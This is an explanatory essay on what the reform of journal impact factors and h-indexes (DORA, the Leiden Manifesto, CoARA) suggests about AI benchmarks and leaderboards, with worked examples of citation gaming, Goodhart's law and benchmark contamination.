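# What the reform of research metrics teaches about AI benchmarks

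## What impact factors, h-indexes and AI leaderboards measure

Research metrics are numbers that summarise scholarly work, usually by counting how often later publications cite it. Universities and funders use two of them, the journal impact factor and the h-index, to judge journals, papers and people. AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring an AI system's answers. Developers, researchers and journalists use the scores to compare systems. A single number saves a lot of reading and testing, but people in both fields have learned to raise it without improving the work behind it.

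Scientists began to organise against their own metrics in the 2010s. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) appeared in 2013 and the Leiden Manifesto in 2015. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) sign an agreement that dates from 2022. Few authors have examined at length what AI evaluators could learn from this history, so much of the comparison must be inferred from two separate literatures. The comparison depends first on what each metric counts.

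### The impact factor

A journal's impact factor is an average. It takes the citations that the journal received in one year to items from the two previous years, and divides them by the number of citable items the journal published in those two years:

$$\text{Impact factor}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to items from 2023 and 2024}}{\text{citable items from 2023 and 2024}}$$

"Citable items" means research articles and reviews. Clarivate calculates the impact factor each year, and its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the example of a small journal with 10 citable items and 8 citations, whose impact factor is 8/10 = 0.8. The medical journal JAMA published 751 citable items in 2002 and 2003, and its contents from those years drew 18,648 citations in 2004, giving it an impact factor of 24.8.

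The impact factor's numerator includes citations to letters and editorials, but its denominator does not count the letters and editorials themselves.

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help choose which journals to cover in the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. Garfield recalled in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (2006) that choosing by volume alone would have passed over small journals that scientists cited heavily. Dividing by size was a sensible correction for this purpose. In 2004, according to the same article, the BMJ had about four times as many total citations as the Annual Review of Immunology, but the Annual Review had published only 51 citable items in the two preceding years. Its impact factor was therefore 52.4, compared with the BMJ's 7.0.

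Evaluators later began to use impact factors to judge people. Garfield (2007), in a talk in Barcelona, said impact factors had become widely used about a decade earlier, when evaluators adopted them as a proxy for the citations a recent paper could be expected to collect. This appealed to evaluators because recent papers have had little time to gather citations, and granting agencies often prefer not to look up every candidate's papers one by one. Authors also use the impact factor to decide where to submit.

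A journal's impact factor is a poor stand-in for the citations of a single article because citations are very unevenly spread. Garfield cites the rule of thumb that 20% of articles may account for 80% of citations. Suppose a journal has ten articles, of which two have 40 citations each, four have 3 and four have 2. The total is 100 and the impact factor is 10, yet eight of the ten articles have three citations or fewer. A hiring committee that credits each author with "a paper in a journal of impact factor 10" is wrong about most of them, even though nobody has cheated.

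Garfield saw "inherent dangers" in using the impact factor to judge individuals. But he noted that most evaluators have no time to read everything, and he quoted with approval a colleague's view that nothing better existed and that the journals hardest to get into tend to have high impact factors. Clarivate's guide now lists using it to assess individual researchers and articles as misuse.

### The h-index

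The h-index, by contrast, was meant for judging people from the start. Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, with faculty hiring, promotion and the award of grants in mind. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. For example, a researcher with five papers, cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 times, has an h-index of 4 because four of the papers have at least four citations each. An h-index of 5 would require all five papers to have at least five citations, and two of them have fewer.

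Hirsch, a physicist, wanted a number without the defects of the obvious alternatives. A count of papers does not show whether anyone read them. One or two big hits, perhaps with many co-authors, can inflate total citations. Citations per paper penalises productive researchers. The h-index rewards a body of work that others have used repeatedly. If the first paper in the example had 1,000 citations instead of 10, h would still be 4. This is useful if the 1,000 citations are a fluke, but it undervalues a paper that founded a field. Hirsch acknowledged that researchers with only a few seminal papers would score poorly.

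Hirsch also suggested, "with large error bars", that an h-index of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at major American research universities, and about 18 for a full professorship. He warned that a single number gives only a rough approximation to a many-sided person, and that committees should remember this when a decision will change someone's life. The thresholds are easier to apply than the warning. He even foresaw that students might compare graduate departments by their collective h-index. In 2021, Fraumann and Mutz's *The h-index* described it as a mainstream indicator, widely used in academia, research management and research policy.

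### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Benchmarks, like the impact factor, began as a modest convenience. Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tried other teams' methods on them. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6% on the shared cards, which was a strong argument for common tests. Highleyman then sent the data to anyone who asked, describing it as an incomplete and temporary standard. Other researchers adopted it anyway, and Orr and Kang argue that they soon forgot his reservations.

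The likeness to Garfield's index, which was also made for a narrow job and then used beyond it, is an inference from the two histories. But Orr and Kang do report one direct link: a dataset can come to look like a rigorous measure partly because so many papers cite it.

The simplest benchmark score is the share of tasks a model passes. A model that solves 850 of 1,000 problems scores 85%. This works when each task has a known right answer or a program can check the result, as in multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and much coding. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by score.

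Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a draft letter, often have no right answer to check against. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people judge the replies instead. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. Between April 2023 and January 2024, it collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

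Votes on pairs still have to become a ranking. Counting how often each model wins would be unfair, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system a strength $\pi$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

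*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the probability that model A beats model B as A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths, an idea it traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of their contests. Against a model C with strength 9, A should win only 25%. A's raw win rate could therefore be anything from 25% to 75%, depending on how often it faces each opponent, while its strength stays at 3.

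Chiang and colleagues write the same model with the natural logarithm of each strength, $\xi = \ln \pi$, so that only the gap between two ratings matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

A's lead over B is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and the formula again gives 75%. The site's software finds the ratings that would make the observed votes most probable. These ratings measure which replies visitors prefer, but not whether those replies are true or useful a week later.

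Singh and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as the de facto standard for comparing such models, with enormous sway over the media, the AI industry and academia. They also say that benchmarks more generally shape research directions and funding. Developers watch the leaderboards to see where they stand and what to work on next. Customers can use the same scores to choose a model, investors to value its maker, and regulators to decide which systems need scrutiny, but Singh and colleagues did not measure how heavily these groups rely on them.

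Most of the benchmarks mentioned so far are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, such as read handwriting or write working code. A safety evaluation tests whether a system does harm, could do harm, or behaves as its makers intend. The scoring can look identical, and Chiang and colleagues mention ToxicChat, a benchmark focused on safety, among the ordinary ones. One test can also serve both purposes. For example, testing whether a model can break into a computer network measures its skill, and the result also bears on how dangerous it could be. A developer may therefore want a high score when marketing the model but a low one when reporting on its safety.

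### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard explanation for why useful numbers become unreliable comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting another quantity that had kept a stable relation to it. In most cases, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the relation broke down once the quantity became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart discussed Britain's experience in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first paper to refer to Goodhart's law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives both this version and the better-known one by the anthropologist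 Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is snappier and claims more. Goodhart described a tendency, and a relation between two quantities, which is a more useful way to think about a test score. A benchmark is informative as long as its scores rise and fall with the ability it was built to detect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI in these terms, saying that once developers optimise for the benchmark, the correlation weakens and the score increasingly reflects the optimising.

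*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows mathematically that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the discrepancies between the measure and the real goal are distributed. The effect is very weak when they follow a normal distribution, in which very large discrepancies are extremely rare. It may be strong when the distribution has heavy tails, so that enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, roughly because a search for the highest score will then tend to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. The law is therefore not a reason to discard every measure that people have an incentive to raise.

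The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decision-making, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor. Unlike Goodhart's sentence, Campbell's covers damage to the activity as well as to the number.

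One of his examples, from Texarkana in the United States, resembles AI benchmarking. Private contractors taught struggling pupils, and their pay depended on the pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal.

Singh and colleagues also invoke Goodhart's law to criticize AI leaderboards, so this use of the law is well established. It is a further inference to treat citation numbers and AI scores as two cases of one problem, because in both, someone's career or revenue depends on a number that they can partly control.

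### Four faults that look alike

When a score misleads, critics tend to reach for the word "gaming". Often something else has gone wrong, and the remedy differs accordingly.

Random error alone can produce small differences in scores. A model with an 80% chance of solving each task will usually score between about 72% and 88% on a test of 100 tasks, and between about 77.5% and 82.5% on a test of 1,000. A two-point lead on the shorter test therefore means very little. Chatbot Arena's published method calculates a margin of error for each rating and counts a rival as ahead of a model only if the rival's whole range lies above the model's. Chance also affects citation counts in small journals. In Clarivate's journal with ten citable items, each citing paper delayed from December to January changes the year's impact factor by 0.1. Garfield thought it mattered very little whether people quoted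 JAMA's figure as 24.8 or 24.831, and since 2024 Clarivate has displayed only one decimal place.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test can give the same result every time and still lack it, and more data will not fix that. The h-index is a precise count, but Hirsch found that the biologists newly elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005 averaged 57 and the physicists and astronomers 44, a difference that reflects citation habits more than the relative merit of the two groups. In AI, Orr and Kang argue that a score on GLUE, a set of language tasks named for "General Language Understanding", represents something much narrower. They also cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

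Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in what the score is meant to measure. A journal editor who presses authors to cite the journal is gaming the impact factor, and so is a developer who tries many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best result gaming the leaderboard. The definition deliberately leaves out motive, which matters for penalties but not for whether a score misleads readers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has the same effect on a score whether someone put them there or a program collected them from the web. Orr and Kang report that a dataset commonly used to train language models contained examples from GLUE's test.

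Goal displacement, in which people pursue the number instead of the original aim, is harder to catch because every figure can be honestly earned. A young physicist who drops an unfashionable problem for a crowded one may well earn a higher h-index with sound papers that colleagues cite. Hirsch noted that people outside the mainstream will not reach the highest values. A laboratory might spend a year making its model better at competition mathematics because a prominent table ranks models on that, and the model might really improve. Singh and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative leaderboard can draw researchers towards less valuable work. A more secure test would confirm the laboratory's score, but it would not make up for the work its staff had set aside to earn it.

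## How impact factors and h-indexes are inflated

A journal's impact factor is its citations divided by its citable items, so the journal can raise it by increasing the first number or reducing the second. The h-index has no denominator and rises only when enough papers cross a citation threshold, so a researcher trying to raise it needs citations to particular papers. Some of the known methods of inflating these metrics are fraud, while others are decisions that a conscientious editor might make anyway.

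### Fewer citable items

An editor can raise a journal's impact factor by moving short pieces out of the research section, because the pieces no longer count in the denominator while citations to them still count in the numerator. JAMA's impact factor for 2004 was 24.8, which is 18,648 citations divided by 751 citable items. If 100 of those items had appeared as commentary and drawn the same citations, the impact factor would have been 18,648/651, or 28.6.

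The 100 reclassified items are a hypothetical example, but an outsider would struggle to tell this kind of reclassification from an ordinary wish to print more commentary. A developer would similarly raise a benchmark percentage by discarding awkward tasks as faulty before calculating it, although this parallel is an inference.

### Articles that attract citations

The numerator leaves more room for inflation, because a few papers can account for most of a journal's citations. The impact factor of *Acta Crystallographica A* rose from 2.38 to 49.93 in a single year. Its 72 papers from 2008 drew 5,966 citations in 2009, and one article accounted for 5,624 of them. The other 71 averaged fewer than five each. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2012) describes this case alongside cases of editorial fraud,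 but the figures alone show only an outlier, which one very useful paper would produce.

Reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should describe, had a smaller effect of the same kind at the International Journal of Surgery, and an editorial rule contributed to it. Riaz Agha, a plastic surgeon and publisher in London, launched the journal in 2003. He and his colleagues published guidelines in it for surgical case reports, case series and cohort studies. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire*, the journals in his group instructed authors to name and cite the relevant guideline in their papers.

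Three of these guidelines (SCARE 2020, PROCESS 2020 and STROCSS 2021) drew 1,185 citations in 2022 and supplied 3.4 points of the journal's impact factor of 15.3. Each citation adds one divided by the number of citable items, so the two figures imply that the journal had about 349 of them:

$$\frac{1{,}185 \text{ citations}}{3.4 \text{ points}} \approx 349 \text{ citable items}$$

Without the three guidelines, the impact factor would have been 11.9. Agha and colleagues also wrote two much-cited COVID-19 reviews that the journal published in 2020, and removing those as well lowers it to 6.9. Five of roughly 349 papers supplied more than half of the impact factor that brought the journal close to JAMA Surgery's 16.9.

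The citation rule explains only part of this. It covered guidelines, not COVID-19 reviews, and some authors would have cited the guidelines without any rule, so it can have added at most 3.4 points through these three papers. But the rule was unusually effective for two reasons. Agha and his colleagues updated the guidelines every two years, so a recent version was always inside the impact factor's two-year window. And most of the papers citing the guidelines appeared in his other journals. In 2024, for example, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in the International Journal of Surgery Case Reports cited his work, as did 573 of the 1,207 in Annals of Medicine and Surgery. These count as citations from other journals, so the flagship journal's self-citation rate would not include them.

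A high impact factor attracts authors and lets a publisher charge them more. The flagship charges $3,900 for a research or review article, almost twice the fee at Annals of Medicine and Surgery. Agha sold his publishing company to Wolters Kluwer in 2022, the year the impact factor peaked. He did not respond to Retraction Watch's requests for comment, and Wolters Kluwer said it was still looking into the matter. He has since started another publishing house, which now publishes the guidelines. The old journals still enforce the rule, so their authors now cite his new company's publications.

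Mario Malički, who helps run a Stanford programme on research rigour, told Retraction Watch that he supported broad citation requirements and that anyone compiling a ranking could easily exclude the required citations. He also thought it very likely that some journals gain prestige from them. Lokman Meho, the bibliometrician who helped with the analysis, agreed that guidelines often deserve citation but objected to requiring it regardless of relevance.

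### Coerced citation and citation stacking

A journal's citations to itself count towards its impact factor. A journal with 100 citable items and 200 citations has an impact factor of 2.0. If its editor persuades 50 authors to each add one reference to something the journal published in the past two years, its impact factor rises to 2.5.

Some editors have asked authors in writing to cite their journal more. Curt Rice's *How journals manipulate the importance of research* (2012) quotes a letter from an editor of the journal Leukemia to an author whose paper was close to acceptance. "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," the editor wrote, and asked for more citations to the journal.

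Eric Fong, a management scholar at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, received two such requests from reputable journals soon after his doctorate. He complied because he needed the publications, and decided to study the practice once he had tenure. The university's *UAH professors expose the “uncomfortably common” practice of coercive citation* describes how he and his colleague Allen Wilhite then emailed a survey to 50,000 people in business and the social sciences. They counted a request as coercive only if the editor named no specific articles and did not say the manuscript had failed to credit anyone.

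Wilhite and Fong received 6,672 responses to their survey about journal editors who pressure authors to cite the editors' own journals. The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% of respondents knew of the practice and that half of those had experienced it themselves. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012) adds that 86% considered it inappropriate, yet 57% said they would comply. Junior academics were more willing to do so. Wilhite and Fong also found that editors tended to target junior academics and papers with few authors, presumably because fewer people would then know about the request.

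The one-in-five figure may be too high, because only about 13% of those emailed replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. If none of the people who ignored the survey had been coerced, the true rate would be under 3%, though that would still be some 1,300 people. The survey also relied on respondents' memories of the previous five years. By one reader's rough count on a Scholarly Kitchen post, they named about 134 journals, 52 of them only once. The post conceded that faulty memory might explain the single mentions, but not the journals that scores of people had named independently.

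A later, broader survey by Fong and Wilhite (2017), *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, drew on more than 12,000 responses from 18 disciplines, including medicine and engineering. *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, a study of citation bias among peer reviewers, reports that 14.1% of these respondents had experienced coercion by editors. Some drop from the first survey was to be expected, because that survey covered only business, economics, psychology and sociology, and coercion was worst in business.

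Fong and Wilhite also argue that coercion might spread because rank is relative. When one journal climbs by coercing citations, its honest rivals drop, and their editors come under pressure to copy it. Journals in the middle and lower ranks have the most to gain, because a few extra citations can move them up several places, and they have less reputation to lose. Some authors pad their reference lists before submitting, without waiting for an editor to ask. The same reasoning should apply to an AI leaderboard, where a rival's inflated score lowers an honest developer's rank, but Fong and Wilhite do not discuss AI.

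Self-citation is easy to spot, and Thomson Reuters, which published the impact factor before Clarivate, could drop a journal from its listings for too much of it. Editors can get round this through citation stacking, in which the editors of two or more journals steer authors towards one another's recent papers. If the journal in the example above swapped 50 references with a partner of the same size, both impact factors would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 with no increase in self-citation. Fong and Wilhite point to earlier research that found small groups of editors, or "citation cartels", doing this. But Wilhite told The Scholarly Kitchen that he found no evidence of cartels in his first survey, and that self-citation takes much less coordination. Citation stacking does happen, but these surveys don't estimate how common it is.

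### Aiming at the h-index

A few extra citations to papers just below the threshold can raise an h-index quickly. The researcher in the earlier example, whose papers had 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations, needs only one more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth to raise the index from 4 to 5. Two new papers would supply these if both cited the fifth paper and one also cited the fourth.

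This is the most refined of three strategies that Christoph Bartneck and Servaas Kokkelmans described in 2011. The other two are to cite one's own papers at random and to cite one's own recent papers. The strategy also works for journals, which Google ranks by a five-year h-index. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues found that one Spanish journal with an h-index of 12 had 16 papers with 10 to 12 citations, each of which needed at most three more to count towards a higher h-index.

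Peer reviewers can also inflate their own citation counts. Of 220 researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences who answered a survey cited in *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, 22.7% said that a reviewer had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewer's own publications.

Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, automatically indexes documents from the web and counts their references, without requiring approval from an editor or reviewer. In April 2012, three researchers at the universities of Granada and Navarra tested how easily this could be exploited. They invented an author called Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador and, in less than half a day, assembled six documents under his name from copied and machine-translated text. Each document cited the same 129 papers by their own research group, for a total of 774 false citations. They put the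 documents on a university web page, and Google Scholar indexed them about three and a half weeks later.

Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, published their own profiles before and after:

| Researcher | Citations before | Citations after | h-index before | h-index after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 | 1,297 | 15 | 17 |
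| Torres-Salinas | 227 | 416 | 9 | 11 |
| Robinson-García | 4 | 29 | 1 | 4 |

The manipulation inflated the h-index less than the raw citation count. Delgado López-Cózar gained 435 citations but only two points of h, because the fake documents cited papers indiscriminately and most of the new citations went to papers that were already above the threshold or still far below it. The youngest researcher, who had almost no track record, went from 1 to 4. A more careful manipulator would have targeted papers just below the threshold. Google removed the fake author two days after the researchers announced the experiment, but for some weeks left up an earlier trial document that they had not mentioned. This suggests that Google was responding to the publicity and had not detected the manipulation itself.

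Eleven years later the same trick still worked, and a market had developed around it. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write 20 articles about fake news, which they attributed to a fictional academic at a fictional university. They uploaded the articles to three sites that host papers without peer review. The academic's Google Scholar profile soon showed 380 citations and an h-index of 19, as 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19. Google Scholar listed the academic as the 36th most cited scholar in "Fake News". One of the sites deleted the articles after two weeks, but their citations continued to count.

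The researchers then posed as this academic and bought 50 citations for $300 from a firm advertising an "H-index & Citations Booster". Within 40 days the citations appeared in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the text. The papers also contained bundles of references to other authors, who were presumably customers too.

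Checking a profile against a more selective database exposes some of this inflation. Ibrahim and colleagues matched each of five real authors with highly suspicious records to a similar author in the same field. They compared each author's citations in their best year on Google Scholar and on Scopus, whose board selects the journals it covers. On average, the suspicious authors' counts were 96% lower on Scopus, and their matches' counts were 43% lower.

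The contrast is striking partly because the researchers chose five of the worst offenders, so it does not show how well the check would catch someone who cheated moderately. Scopus is also vulnerable, since it included 14 of the 22 journals in which the firm said it could place citations.

Such extreme profiles seem to be rare. Among more than 1.6 million profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues found 114 authors who had both a sudden jump in citations and at least one paper citing them 18 times or more. Their filter would miss anyone who bought citations slowly. But a hiring committee may well come across a doctored profile, since over 60% of the academics in their survey who considered citations looked them up on Google Scholar. Only 574 of the more than 30,000 people they contacted at leading universities answered the survey.

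### Does the h-index still track scientific reputation?

Even an h-index built entirely from real citations may have become less informative. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) tests whether researchers with higher h-indexes had also won more scientific awards, from Nobel Prizes to fellowships of learned societies. It makes this comparison year by year for the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, using both Scopus and Google Scholar.

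Their main statistic was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are uncorrelated. For physicists in Scopus, τ was 0.34 in 2010, which means that the h-index and the awards put about two in every three pairs of physicists in the same order. By 2019, τ was 0.00. Physics was an extreme case, but the average over all fields and both databases also fell, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

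Koltun and Hafner connect the fall with changes in authorship. Among their physicists, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Large collaborations list every member on every paper, and each member gets full credit for its citations, so a junior participant can have much the same h-index as the scientists who led the work. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index, the average correlation was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. The correlation for the ordinary h-index still fell after they excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, so giant collaborations explain only part of the decline.

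Awards are an imperfect measure. About three quarters of the 4,000 researchers had none, prizes often come decades after the work, and prize committees may look at citation counts themselves. Restricting the study to highly cited people probably weakens the correlations too, because it leaves out most of the range of citation counts. But these problems affect the level of τ more than its direction of change, and the correlation still declined when Koltun and Hafner changed the statistic, the set of awards and the set of researchers.

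They did not show that gaming caused it. Particle physics needs large teams regardless of what universities count. But when every author gets full credit, they lose little by adding a colleague who did nothing, a practice known as honorary authorship. Fong and Wilhite point out that adding a sixth author reduces each person's share of the credit only from 20% to 17%, and the h-index does not divide credit at all.

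### Fraud and permitted optimisation

Many practices fall between buying citations, which is fraud, and commissioning a useful review article, which is not. Nobody can classify these practices from a citation record alone. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, every scientist builds on their own earlier work, so it is virtually impossible to be certain whether a given self-citation was necessary.

Editors' letters can be just as ambiguous. Two authors posted rejection letters under The Scholarly Kitchen's article. In each, the editor cited the lack of references to the journal as a sign that the paper belonged elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a paper suits a journal's audience, though a suspicious reader could take it as a hint to add some references next time. The innocent reading seems better, since both editors rejected the papers outright instead of asking for changes.

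The surgery journals' rule would not have counted as coercion in Wilhite and Fong's first survey. It specified which articles to cite, gave a reason, and appeared in the public instructions to authors. Even so, it could add more to an impact factor than many secret letters. A definition of misconduct that depends on secrecy or an editor's bad faith will miss methods like this one. For someone reading the score, it matters more that a required citation is poor evidence of influence. Tuning a model to a benchmark within the published rules raises a similar difficulty, though this comparison is again an inference.

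### Did paying for papers make Australian research worse?

It is easier to show that people respond to a metric than to show that their response harmed science. The best-known attempt to show harm concerns Australia, which began distributing some university funding by number of papers published in the 1990s. Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* found that the country's share of publications in the Science Citation Index had risen by 25% in a decade. But its citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and it was falling further behind ninth place. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation that tied funding to the number of papers, with little attention to their quality. Reformers have used the case as a warning, including in the Leiden Manifesto.

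In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with data covering a longer period and rejected Butler's conclusion. They reported that Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research after the change. They wrote that if funding by output had any effect on quality, it was positive. They also had trouble finding the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data.

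Part of the dispute is about timing. Accounts date the funding scheme to either the early or the mid-1990s, but Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, which leaves little time for researchers to have changed their habits, written the papers and collected the citations. Purnell (2019) reports in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* that Butler's answer was that universities knew the policy was coming and adapted well before it formally took effect. That is plausible, but it makes her explanation harder to test, since almost any date would then fit.

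The two sides also meant different things by a decline. Butler stressed that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though the increase was smaller than in lower-impact ones, and she denied that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor. A country can slip in a ranking of average impact while its total impact grows. If it goes from 100 papers averaging 10 citations to 125 averaging 9, the average falls by 10% and the total rises by 12.5%. But the two sides still disagreed, because her critics held that the average had improved too. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and tried to explain the conflict. According to Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, he thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims.

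Gareev and Peker found a similar split in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions that published more per researcher tended to have higher field-adjusted citation impact but a smaller share of their papers in top-quartile journals. Two competent teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions, one agreeing with Butler because it looked only at journals and the other agreeing with her critics because it looked only at citations. These are associations within Russia, so they cannot settle what happened in Australia.

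Norway also paid for publications, but it paid more for those in a higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations and evaluation, reports that under Norway's scheme impact did not decline and publications did not shift towards weaker journals. But *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2017) argues that a paper contrasting the two countries in this way drew conclusions that its own evidence contradicted.

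Academics do seem to produce more of whatever the rules count. Purnell's own study concerns Indonesia, where promotion guidelines from 2012 onwards encouraged publication in internationally indexed sources without distinguishing journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker and easier to publish. The share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far beyond the global norm, and no other country in South East Asia showed the same pattern. Purnell considers the promotion rules the most likely cause. He does not show that Indonesian science suffered. The Australian dispute suggests that this would be hard to show, because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done under different rules. Critics who say that leaderboards have made AI research worse, rather than just different, face the same problem, although none of the studies of Australia or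 Indonesia makes that comparison.

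## What DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and CoARA asked for, and what changed

The case for reform rested partly on evidence that metrics had made science worse, and partly on the objection that committees were using metrics to judge things they did not measure. Reformers proposed three different remedies. DORA's signatories agree to stop using one kind of metric for one purpose. The Leiden Manifesto accepts metrics but sets conditions on their use. Organisations that sign CoARA's agreement promise to rely mainly on expert judgement.

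### DORA's ban on journal metrics

DORA began with a meeting of journal editors and publishers in San Francisco on 16 December 2012, during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology. In *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, an editorial for a journal whose publisher took part, Cagan (2013) recalled a consensus that the impact factors of many cell biology journals did not reflect the value of the work in them. The group published its recommendations in May 2013.

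The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* gives four reasons for distrusting the impact factor. Citations within a journal are very unevenly spread, fields differ, editors can manipulate the figure, and the public cannot see the data behind it. Signatories therefore agree not to use journal metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", to assess a scientist's contributions, or to decide on hiring, promotion or funding. That is the first of 18 recommendations, and the rest divide the work among the people who could change things:

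| Addressed to | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 1: Do not use journal metrics to judge papers or people |
| Funders | 2–3: State the criteria for grants and put a paper's content ahead of its metrics or journal; consider datasets, software and influence on policy and practice |
| Universities and other institutions | 4–5: Do the same for hiring, tenure and promotion |
| Publishers | 6–10: Stop advertising the impact factor, or print it beside other measures; offer metrics for single articles; state what each author contributed; free reference lists for reuse; relax limits on references and favour original research over reviews |
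| Suppliers of metrics | 11–14: Publish data and methods; license the data for reuse; define manipulation and the response to it; allow for differences between fields and types of article |
| Researchers | 15–18: Judge content when sitting on committees; cite original findings; present a range of evidence about one's own work; challenge misuse of the impact factor |

The ban is narrower than DORA's reputation suggests. The declaration mentions the h-index only once, in a list of measures that publishers might print next to the impact factor. A committee could ignore journals, rank its candidates by h-index and still comply with recommendation 1, although this would go against recommendation 15, under which committee members should judge scientific content. Recommendation 15 is also in some tension with recommendation 17, under which candidates supply article metrics to committees that should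 not decide by them. The two are compatible if a metric is used only to support a claim about a particular paper, such as that other laboratories have used its method.

A narrow ban is easy to check. Anyone can see whether an application form includes a question about impact factors, but outsiders can't tell whether a committee read the papers. A comparable rule for AI would bar a hospital from treating a model's overall leaderboard rank as evidence that it can summarise patient records. The declaration does not discuss AI, so this parallel is an inference.

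### The Leiden Manifesto's ten conditions

Specialists in research indicators and their colleagues published the Leiden Manifesto in Nature (Hicks, Wouters et al., 2015) because they wanted evaluators to use the indicators properly. They admitted that its ten principles would not be new to other specialists. But specialists are rarely present when an evaluator reports to a university's administrators, and a scientist who wanted to contest an evaluation had to search obscure journals for arguments.

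Under Principle 1 of the Leiden Manifesto, numbers should support expert assessment without replacing it. Under Principle 7, evaluators should judge individual researchers by reading their work. The h-index shows the danger of relying on one number. It can rise with age even if a researcher publishes nothing new, and it depends on the database. Some computer scientists have an h-index of about 10 in Web of Science and 20 to 30 in Google Scholar. Hicks and Wouters still see a use for numbers, which can challenge a reviewer's bias.

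Under principles 2, 3 and 6 of the Leiden Manifesto, evaluators should measure performance against the mission of the institution, group or researcher, protect excellent work of local relevance, and allow for differences between fields. For example, the Web of Science is mostly in English, and the Spanish sociologists who are highly cited in it have tended to work on abstract models or American data. Those who study Spanish labour law publish in journals it may not cover. In another case, a group of historians in a psychology department received a low rating in a national assessment because they wrote books.

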